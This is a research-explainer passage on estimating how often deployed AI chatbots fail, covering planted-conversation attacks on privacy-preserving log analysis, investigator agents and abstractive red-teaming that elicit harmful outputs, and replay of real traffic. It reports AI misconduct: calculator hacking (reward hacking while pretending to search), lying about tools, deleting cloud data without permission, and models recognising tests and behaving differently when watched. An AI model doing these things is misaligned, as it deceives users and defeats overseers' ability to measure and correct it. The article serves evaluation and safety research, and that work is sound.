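Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible the attack would be, and described better filtering and limits on access as possible defenses. It also reported that outside testers in the pilot could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider that an outside researcher, or someone who knows one, could plant conversations before a study.

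The attack would be much harder on the real system. If Anthropic sampled 1% of its conversations, the attacker would have to insert about 4,900 to get 49 into the sample, and couldn't control exactly how many were selected. The target's conversation would also have only a 1% chance of being included. Annamalai and colleagues found that fewer conversations were vulnerable as the total number grew, though the attacker's answers stayed accurate at 100,000. They argue that Clio's privacy now depends mainly on the difficulty of inserting enough conversations, possibly millions. One of them, Kairouz, also helped design Urania, whose privacy guarantee holds even if an attacker controls every other conversation.

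Planted conversations can distort rates as well as expose secrets. If 49 fake phishing requests succeeded in a sample of a million, they would raise the measured rate from 1.5 per million to 50.5. Differential privacy offers little protection against this, because it limits the effect of a single conversation, not the combined effect of 49. The developer would have to look for near-identical messages, as with any other campaign.

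## How likely a user is to write the prompt

Grading or searching logs requires production traffic, which outside researchers usually don't have and developers don't have before launch. Both can still estimate how likely a user is to write the prompt that caused a failure. They can do this with a user model, which is trained to predict what users write and can assign a probability to any prompt. Converting this probability into a failure rate takes several more steps.

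### The probability of one prompt

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a prompt x with T tokens is the product of these probabilities:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | all earlier tokens)

Every extra token lowers the product, so long prompts have tiny probabilities even when they are fluent. Perplexity removes the effect of length by averaging over the tokens:

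perplexity = p(x)^(−1/T)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's uncertainty about each token is, on average, the same as in a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

A 30-token question with a perplexity of 20 therefore has a probability of 20⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻³⁹. If each of the imaginary assistant's 100 million weekly conversations began with a random draw from the user model, this question would appear word for word about once in 10³¹ weeks. Yet it could be an ordinary question, such as how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. Users rarely write the same prompt twice unless they copy it or it is very short, such as a greeting.

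The probability of a single prompt is also a poor way to rank prompts. Ten tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 5,000 have a probability of about 10⁻³⁷, roughly 100 times that of the carpet question. People ask about wine stains far more often than they type gibberish, but they word the question in a huge number of ways.

### Adding up the wordings

To estimate how often the trigger occurs, a developer needs the total probability of all the prompts that belong to the failure class C:

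P(C) = Σ p(x), over every prompt x in C

If the user model is right, this total is the trigger frequency. To see how it behaves, suppose that at each of the 30 positions in a prompt there are 20 equally likely tokens, and that some of them would leave the meaning intact. If m of the 20 would, the class has m³⁰ wordings and a total probability of (m/20)³⁰:

| Tokens that keep the meaning, out of 20 | Total probability of the class | Conversations in a week |
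|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³⁹ | None |
| 10 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.09 |
| 13 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 240 |
| 14 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2,250 |

The red team's prompt has a perplexity of 20 in every row, so its perplexity does not indicate whether the trigger appears thousands of times a week or never.

Nobody can list all the wordings, but a developer can have the user model write many prompts and count how many belong to the class. This takes little compute and exposes no new private conversations. As with a sample from the logs, rare classes yield few examples, so a class with a probability of 2.4 per million would appear only two or three times in a million generated prompts. Errors in the user model also multiply across tokens. If the model makes every token in these 30-token prompts 10% less likely than it should be, the estimate is too low by a factor of about 24.

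### From an unnatural prompt to a rare failure

When a red team finds a bizarre prompt that scores as unnatural, concluding that the failure is rare requires assuming that the failure needs this wording, that users write independently of one another, and that the user model matches real users.

Suppose a red team gets the imaginary assistant to write a phishing email by using a rambling story about a bank managed by dragons. Users are unlikely to write that story, but the assistant may also comply when someone asks for "a sample security notice from a bank". If it does, the story's low probability matters only for a failure class defined so narrowly that it requires the story.

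The assumption that users write their prompts independently fails when people copy prompts from each other. If somebody posts the dragon prompt online and 5,000 people paste it into the assistant in a week, it appears in 50 of every million conversations, however high its perplexity. Gibberish is as easy to paste as a question. How far such prompts spread depends on who sees them and whether they still work, and a user model can't estimate either from the text.

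People copy prompts often enough to distort public collections of chatbot conversations. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports large numbers of identical or nearly identical prompts in these collections. Many told the chatbot to act as a "Midjourney Prompt Generator", which writes instructions for an image model. The researchers removed this material and then deleted exact duplicates. This cleaning is sensible for learning how people write, but a model trained on the resulting data will badly underestimate how often people send a popular prompt.

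### How closely simulated users match real ones

Most tests of whether language models behave like real users have the model play the user in a conversation. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested 24 of these simulators in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from the WildChat collection. For each conversation, they gave the simulator the real user's goal and let it talk to an assistant.

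A language model then described how each user, real or simulated, made requests, gave background and reacted to answers. The researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 groups and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. As a baseline, they compared real users with other real users who had similar goals.

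| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM-opinion, trained to simulate people | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on WildChat | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

The closest simulator was about 9 times as far from real users as real users were from each other in coding, and about 20 times as far in writing. UserLM-8b's result may be too favorable, because its training data overlaps with the test conversations.

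When Mehri and colleagues compared raw text instead of descriptions of behavior, all the simulators looked close to real users. The researchers attribute this to shared words and topics. Perplexity may have the same problem because it also measures text. A model can assign high probability to users' sentences and still be wrong about how often users push back, leave out details or change their minds.

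The test gave the simulators real users' goals, which made it easier than estimating trigger frequency. The simulators didn't have to predict how many people want help with a cover letter and how many want a phishing email. A simulator could match real users perfectly in this test and still get that ratio wrong by a factor of a thousand.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 customer service tasks, such as changing a flight. It combined similarity in behavior, task success and ratings of the service into a score from 0 to 100. People compared with other people scored 92.7, and the best simulator scored 76.0. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their information at once and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake, so agents completed more tasks with them than with people.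 A failure that occurs mainly when a user is vague or angry would look rarer in simulation than it is in real use.

The study's participants were paid to play assigned roles, so real customers may differ from the simulators even more than they did. Accuracy on one task also doesn't carry over to another. HumanLM-opinion came within 0.001 of the best simulator on coding conversations but scored only 46.9 when simulating a customer.

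### Investigator agents

In 2023, automated attacks such as GCG often produced gibberish. Perplexity filters, which reject any prompt above a chosen perplexity, were an obvious defense. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) note in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* that gibberish prompts are easy to detect. Their method searches for fluent prompts, so a perplexity filter does little to screen them out.

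An investigator agent is a language model trained to write prompts that draw a chosen output from a target model. Li and colleagues trained theirs in three stages:

1. They collected prompts and the target model's responses, and trained the investigator to guess the prompt from the response.
2. They rewarded it for prompts that made the chosen output more likely.
3. They repeated the second stage several times, penalizing strategies that the investigator had already found.

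The quantity they tried to maximize combines success, variety and fluency. For a chosen output y, it is

average of log m(y | x) + β₁ × entropy + β₂ × average of log m(x)

The averages run over the investigator's prompts x. The target model gives the output y with probability m(y | x), and m(x) is the probability it assigns to the prompt. The entropy is higher when the investigator writes more varied prompts, and β₁ and β₂ set the weights on variety and fluency.

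On a set of 50 harmful requests, the best of 25 prompts succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B 98% of the time after the first round of the search. The next three rounds, which had to find new strategies, had success rates of 88%, 80% and 86%. Prompts from one round tended to ask the model to play a criminal, while those from another asked for a single short example. These results are direct evidence that a failure can occur without the wording in which a red team found it.

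The fluency term doesn't make the prompts typical of what users write. One successful prompt asked the model to be an "evil criminal mastermind" and dictated the first words of its answer. Because the search rewards fluency, a prompt's low perplexity mainly shows that the search worked as intended.

The mathematics comes closer to a frequency than the experiments do. Li and colleagues point out that if β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the ideal investigator draws its prompts from

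m(x | y) = m(x) × m(y | x) ÷ m(y)

These are the prompts that probably came before y, given that y occurred. The probability that y occurs is m(y), the sum of m(x) × m(y | x) over all prompts. This sum is the prevalence identity with a language model in place of the users.

With both settings at 1, the quantity being maximized cannot exceed log m(y), so it gives a lower bound on the prevalence in this imaginary population. If the investigator finds only strategies that account for 1% of the occurrences, the bound is at most 1% of m(y). But the imaginary population consists of texts that are likely under the target model, not messages from users. Li and colleagues also chose settings such as 0.6 and 0.1 to get varied and successful prompts, and the bound doesn't hold for those.

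### The propensity bound

If the target model almost never fails, an investigator gets almost no successes to learn from. Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, proposed the propensity bound in 2025 to solve this problem. On 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce describes it as a lower bound on "how often and how much" a model's responses meet written criteria. Because "how often" sounds like a rate in real use, it matters which prompts it refers to.

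The method uses a modified version of the target that fails readily. For a prompt x, the modified model writes a response y, and a judge gives it a score S between 0 and 1. Suppose the original model would write y with probability m(y | x) and the modified one with probability m′(y | x). Weighting each response by m ÷ m′ corrects for having sampled from the wrong model. If f(x) is the average score of the original model's responses, then

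f(x) ≥ average of [S × m(y | x) ÷ m′(y | x)]

where the average runs over the modified model's responses. The two sides are equal if the modified model can produce every response that scores above zero. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

log f(x) ≥ average of [log S + log m(y | x) − log m′(y | x)]

The right-hand side is the bound for one prompt. If every response from the modified model is a complete failure, and each is 10,000 times less likely under the original model, then the original model fails on average at least once in 10,000 responses. A developer can learn this from a handful of responses instead of tens of thousands.

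The bound can be loose. If half the responses are 100 times less likely under the original model and half are 10,000 times less likely, the weighted average gives a failure rate of at least 0.5%, but the average of the logarithms gives only 0.1%.

The analysis so far covers a single prompt. The full training goal in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) averages the score over prompts that the investigator writes, so the bound applies to Σ q(x) × f(x), where q(x) is the probability that the investigator writes x. Like any red team's average, this sum does not include the probability that a user writes x.

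In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, Schwettmann explains that the techniques find situations that may produce a behavior but do not establish how likely those situations are in real use. She suggests measuring the behavior on user data where researchers have it, and otherwise building realistic simulated users to compare models.

The propensity bound could in principle become a lower bound on prevalence. If the investigator were never more than a million times as likely as a user to write any prompt, the prevalence would be at least a millionth of the investigator's average. But training concentrates the investigator on a few successful prompts, which can make the bound too small to be useful. If it settled on a single 30-token prompt with a user probability of 10⁻³⁹, the guaranteed prevalence would be at most 10⁻³⁹.

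Transluce has since published conditional failure rates for many prompts. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to find more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior in six open-weight models. They estimated each rate by sampling many responses, and the rates range from 1% to nearly 100%.

Many of the prompts look like ordinary messages. In one, a user who has spent three hours scrubbing kitchen tiles asks for a good grout cleaner, and a model called Inkling recommends baking soda and then makes a sexual advance. Plenty of people ask about grout, but this prompt also mentions being on hands and knees, exhausted and "a total mess". The catalog doesn't show how many users add such details or whether the model would fail without them. *Toward a public science of model behavior* treats exploring a wide range of inputs as a complement to tests based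 on real use.

### Abstractive red-teaming

Rahn and colleagues address the problem of wording by searching for categories of queries instead of single prompts, a method they call abstractive red-teaming. A category is a short list of attributes, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." If a model often fails on queries in a category, users can trigger the failure without typing the researchers' examples.

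To keep the search close to real use, the researchers collected 1.4 million queries, 85% of them from the public chatbot collections WildChat and LMSYS. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed ten attributes of each query, and the researchers trained two small language models on this data. The category generator produces each category about as often as it appears in the data, and the query generator writes realistic queries that fit a given category.

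The researchers tested for violations of 12 principles from an early version of Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Two of the principles are that the assistant should not be sexist and that it should not claim to have a life history. For each principle, they trained a model to score how badly a response violates it. A category's score is the average over 16 generated queries, with one response to each.

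An optional filter gives the lowest possible score to queries that openly ask for bad behavior. Without it, the search often finds less surprising queries, in which the user is trying to provoke the model.

The researchers used two search algorithms:

- **Category-level reinforcement learning** trains the category generator to write categories that score higher. The query generator stays fixed, so the queries remain fairly natural.
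- **Query-category iteration** keeps the five worst query-response pairs found so far. Claude describes what the five queries have in common, and this description becomes the new category. The algorithm then tries queries from parts of that description and from random categories, and again keeps the five worst.

The searches across seven models found failures on some innocent-looking requests. GPT-4.1 Mini recommended improvised blades and lockpicks when asked for prison survival tools. When asked in Chinese for a casual essay about the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about its childhood and its mother's New Year preparations.

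For comparison, the researchers also drew categories at random from the generator, which Rahn and colleagues liken to "simulating a deployment". Each method could send 102,400 queries to the target model. These are the average scores of the best category found in three runs against GPT-4.1 Mini:

| Principle | Random sampling | Reinforcement learning | Query-category iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
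| No threats to humanity or support for AI supremacy | 1.5 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| No support for illegal behavior | −1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| No religious discrimination | −1.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

The scores are not percentages and are comparable only within a row. Both searches also beat random sampling on the three other models in this comparison. Query-category iteration usually needed fewer queries to find a bad category, but reinforcement learning often ended with a slightly higher score.

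The comparison shows that the searches are efficient, but they show only that the worst categories exist, while the random runs also give an upper limit on how common those categories are. At 16 queries per category, each random run could test 6,400 categories, or 19,200 across the three runs. Judging by the averages, none of the runs came near a score of 10 on AI supremacy. If so, by the rule of three, categories that score near 10 make up less than about 0.016% of what the generator writes. If that were also their share of conversations, the imaginary assistant could still receive up to 16,000 such conversations a week.

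### From a category to a rate

How often a category of prompts causes failures in real use depends on the category's share of real traffic and the model's failure rate within it. Rahn and colleagues measured the failure rate within a few categories. One category was queries in Russian asking for a certain number of drawbacks of Paris, based on tourists' complaints. Claude 3.5 Haiku described migrants as a problem in 29% of its responses to these queries. Changing any one attribute, for example by asking about Rome or writing in Polish, lowered the rate.

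The category generator can't supply the missing share because it gives the probability of producing a particular description, rather than the share of queries that fit it. "The query is in English" fits a large part of all queries, but the generator seldom produces exactly that description. A query with ten attributes also fits 1,023 different combinations of one or more of them. The training data contains only deduplicated opening messages from public collections, whose users may differ greatly from a product's customers.

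A log classifier could estimate the share of conversations that fit a category, because the category is already defined in writing. The developer can ask a grader whether each conversation in a random sample is in Russian, asks about drawbacks of Paris, and so on. The developer has to count the conversations that have all the attributes, since multiplying the separate shares would assume that Russian speakers ask about drawbacks of Paris as often as everyone else. Rahn and colleagues similarly propose using classifiers to flag risky kinds of conversation after release.

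Suppose the grader finds 40 conversations that match the trigger in a sample of a million. With a failure rate of 29%, the estimated prevalence is 11.6 per million, and the uncertainty in the count of 40 gives a 95% interval of about 8 to 16. A grader looking for the failure itself would find about 12 cases, with an interval of about 6 to 21. Counting the trigger gives a narrower interval because the trigger is more common than the failure, and the developer can reuse the count for the next model. This advantage disappears if the 29% is uncertain or if real users' queries differ from the generated ones. False alarms are as serious a problem here as in any other count of rare events.

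As with the phishing requests, a broader category can have a lower failure rate and still produce more failures in total. Both search algorithms select for a high average score, regardless of the category's size. Reinforcement learning especially tends to add attributes as it runs, and one of its categories for GPT-4.1 Mini had more than ten, including profanity in Spanish. A developer that wants to reduce total failures should therefore also measure broader versions of each category.

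### A rate, a ranking or a filter

A naturalness score can't serve as a failure rate, because it applies to one wording and doesn't measure how often the model fails. It is also unreliable for ranking failures, because a fluent prompt may describe a situation that almost nobody is in, and an awkward one may have thousands of plain equivalents. Ranking whole classes by their total probability is more defensible, but only when the totals differ by far more than the user model's likely error. The size of that error is unknown, because neither Li and colleagues nor Rahn and colleagues checked their methods against how often such prompts occur in a deployed product.

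A prompt's naturalness score is still useful as a filter. It can keep an automated search away from gibberish and help a developer decide which findings to look up in the logs first. But a low score is a poor reason to dismiss a finding. If a prompt scores as unnatural, the developer should rewrite the request in several plain ways and test those too. If only the odd wording causes the failure, the developer can search the logs for the exact text to see whether people have started copying it.

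## Replaying real conversations with a new model

A developer that already runs a chatbot can use people's real messages instead of predicting them with a user model. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which takes the opening part of real conversations with an existing model and has an unreleased model write the next reply. The share of these new replies that contain a failure is the forecast for the new model. In the prevalence identity, the old model's traffic supplies p(x) and the new model supplies f(x).

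### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers who tested the method, describe five steps:

1. The developer draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
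3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, freezes the instructions for the graders, and calculates how often each failure occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After the release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the results with the forecasts.

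Suppose someone asks the assistant to polish an email, then to make it look as if it came from a bank. The replay keeps both requests and the old model's answer to the first. The new model answers only the second request.

The researchers applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-5 series of "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they answer. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 categories of behavior. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others covered dishonesty, such as lying about a tool's results. The sample excluded the kinds of traffic listed earlier, such as temporary chats and API requests, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining ChatGPT traffic.

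The check after release compares two rates that both come from a grader, so the grader's mistakes can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. If the predicted rate is 1 per 100,000 replies and the true rate turns out to be 5, the forecast is off by a factor of 5. But if the grader also wrongly flags 10 harmless replies per 100,000 both times, the measured rates are about 11 and 15, and the forecast seems to be off by a factor of only about 1.4.

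### How good the forecasts were

Before launching a model, a developer needs to know at least whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation and OpenAI's difficult prompts predicted this for nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases, or 27 cases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these, and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (the 54% mentioned earlier).

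Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the scores predicted no change. In the other 10 cases, predictions from the difficult prompts were right 7 times and those from the simulation 9 times. When the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation's predictions were right in 8 of 14 cases and the difficult prompts' in 9.

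The researchers also compared the predicted rates with the real ones and found a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale across 60 pairs (20 categories and three releases). But common failures tend to stay common from one model to the next, so even a crude forecast gets a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for reusing the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2. The median error for both is about a factor of 1.5.

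These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

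The researchers had predicted that the simulation would forecast failure rates better than assuming that every rate stays the same. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score measures how improbable the observed number of failures would be if the forecast were right, which gives common failures more weight. The simulation lost the most on fabricated facts, where its forecast was off by a factor of 2.5, and gained almost as much by predicting that the rate of lying about tools would triple.

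The simulation was closer than the guess of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But this comparison favors the simulation, because it includes only categories where the guess of no change is wrong by at least that factor. Before the release, a developer also can't know which categories these will be, only which forecasts differ from the current rate. For GPT-5.4, 8 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in 5 of them.

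Harassment was one of the three that didn't. The forecast of 36.5 implied a large fall from 56.0, but a replay of GPT-5.2 itself had given only 37.6. Comparing the two replays would have suggested almost no change, which is much closer to what happened. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, published in July 2026, therefore compares one simulation with another, so that errors common to both largely cancel.

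Williams and colleagues registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release. They then improved the replay and registered a second set after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates they would use to check the forecasts. After looking, they found that they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the guess that rates would not change look worse. They also corrected the estimates based on difficult prompts. With these corrections, the simulation beat the difficult-prompt estimates in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers say this result should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

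OpenAI had no such check for the next model because, by the time it released GPT-5.6, it had changed the replay system too much to compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with the real rates. A developer that keeps improving its method should therefore keep the old version running until it has checked the forecasts it made with that version.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. For example, it might enter a sum into the tool and present the answer as something it looked up. This form of reward hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1.

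When the researchers later replayed older conversations, with GPT-5.1 writing new replies, their automated audit found the behavior. OpenAI could therefore have discovered it before the release, even though the older model's replies did not contain it. This was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, and it was quite common, so the result is only weak evidence that the audit would find rarer kinds.

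For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If the imaginary assistant had the same rates, its developer would expect 8,500 cases among 500 million weekly replies and get 176,000. The real rate roughly tripled from GPT-5.2's 11.0, but the simulation predicted a large drop, which might have led a developer to conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

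A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the real product or because people use the new model differently. To separate these causes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4. If the replay were perfect, the failure rates would match the real ones apart from chance, so any larger difference comes from the replay. They then compared these rates with those in GPT-5.4's replies to openings from GPT-5.2's conversations. Both replays use the same model and replay system, so the difference between them comes from the openings.

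Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the replay. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, a problem they have since fixed. The GPT-5.6 system card reports that when GPT-5.5's conversations were replayed with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior.

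Shifts in use may matter more than this result suggests. The researchers measured GPT-5.4's real rates one to three weeks after its release, when users had little time to discover what it could do. They also found that a typical failure's rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI updated the models' instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation.

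Chance probably explains some of it too. The researchers had about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations from seven weeks, so a failure that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies would appear only once or twice a week on average. Still, they suggest sampling openings from the most recent traffic, because older conversations are less likely to resemble what the new model will receive.

### When a model recognizes a test

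Replay also avoids the problem that models often recognize ordinary tests. A model that behaves well only when it expects someone to check will fail less often in tests than in use. Tests can also overstate the failure rate, because a model may act recklessly if it thinks nothing around it is real. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already affected alignment test results.

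Training can make models more likely to recognize when they are being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, describes alignment training that at least doubled how often a model showed awareness of being tested. If a model does better on tests after such training, part of the improvement may come from recognizing the tests more often.

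Williams and colleagues measured test awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how others would grade or monitor it.

| Source of the conversation | Identified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
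|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against instructions) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a public programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Across all the ordinary tests, the detector was right at least 98.9% of the time. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

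Replay looks like real use, as expected, since most of each transcript is a real conversation. In a forum discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues, one commenter points out that models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly. Such surprises may be rarer in a replay that doesn't simulate tools, which could explain the slightly lower rates in replay.

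Two of the three measures depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Sol may have recognized fewer tests, or recognized them without writing that it had. GPT-6 Astra showed more awareness of being tested, and Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment.

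### Replaying work that uses tools

To replay a chat about wine stains, the new model needs only the earlier messages. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls to read files, run programs or contact other services, and the result of each call depends on things outside the conversation. It is often impossible to recreate all of these things exactly. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems would be dangerous, because it could delete data or leak secrets during the test.

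OpenAI's solution is to have another language model invent the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, and gave the simulating model four kinds of help:

- the original conversation, so that it could return the same result for the same tool call and reproduce errors that had occurred
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could actually run commands
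- a database of earlier tool calls and their responses
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

They then showed a judge, also a language model, a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

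A simulation could look realistic enough to fool a judge and still leave out the rare situations in which agents misbehave, so the researchers also checked its failure rates. They replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 and got rates of misaligned behavior close to the real ones. The GPT-5.6 system card describes a test on a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation predicted that this model would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' use of the model.

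In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol, a reduction of 53%. Because there were so few cases, the 95% interval for the reduction is wide, from about 30% to 69%.

Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Replay may therefore have less of an advantage with simulated tools than in ordinary chats. Part of the gap with the original traffic could reflect differences between models, since several models produced that traffic. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra did better only because it recognized the test, although it could have recognized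 some tests without mentioning it.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers without access to OpenAI's private conversations can replay public ones instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT traffic. Using WildChat, they picked the model with the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

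*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models and 19 categories. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 could therefore mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110. The forecasts can separate very common failures from very rare ones, but they cannot rank failures of similar frequency. Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, even though the conversations are older than the behavior.

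The forecasts were much worse for the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or about having finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. They must have calculated this differently from their other averages, because they also give an average error of only 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, including these six. The forecasts were probably poor because WildChat contains few conversations of the right kind. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

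Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behavior rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll tested more models and found a rise from 3.6 to 4.0. The effect was largest for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. A grader often needs the reasoning to tell whether an overconfident answer conceals uncertainty, because the answer can look the same either way.

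Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. They used GPT-5.4 to check the models' replies to 10,000 prompts for any misaligned behavior. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial conversations, and the WildChat and Petri rankings of those models were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). The researchers suggest that both methods may partly measure general quality, such as how often a model makes things up. A ranking also doesn't show how often misaligned behavior occurs, and outsiders can't check WildChat forecasts against the other companies' real traffic. WildChat's conversations came from users of OpenAI's models, so its forecasts may be less accurate for other chatbots.

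### Rare failures, long conversations and new uses

Like any random sample, a replay can easily miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing when a million are replayed. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The imaginary assistant's original failure, at 0.3 per million replies, is about 17 times rarer than that. Oversampling suspicious conversations and correcting the estimate for the oversampling would help, as would extrapolating from the replies that came closest to failing.

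A new kind of failure has to be even more common for the audit to detect it. The researchers audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kind of misalignment. They conclude that any new kind occurs in fewer than about 1 in 35,000 replies. This assumes that the audit notices every new kind that appears at least ten times, which they didn't test directly. The GPT-5.5 system card describes a test of a related monitor for coding agents, in which OpenAI removed one known category at a time from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases as at least medium severity, but it rated less than half of them as serious, the level that human reviewers mainly read.

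The method also simulates only one reply. If a new model flatters users slightly more in every message, someone with a delusion might become much more convinced over 50 messages. In a replay, the old model wrote all the earlier replies, so the user hasn't reacted to any flattery from the new one. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several replies. That may hold for most of their categories, but it is weak evidence about failures that build up slowly, especially since doing so requires a simulated user who reacts as a real one would.

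Finally, old conversations contain only requests that people thought worth making to the old model. The tested releases were fairly similar, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the forecasts would stay accurate if a new model were much more capable. If the imaginary assistant gained the ability to send emails, scammers might ask it to run an entire phishing campaign. Last month's conversations would contain few such requests, if any, even if the developer replayed millions of conversations.

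## Extrapolating from small tests to millions of uses

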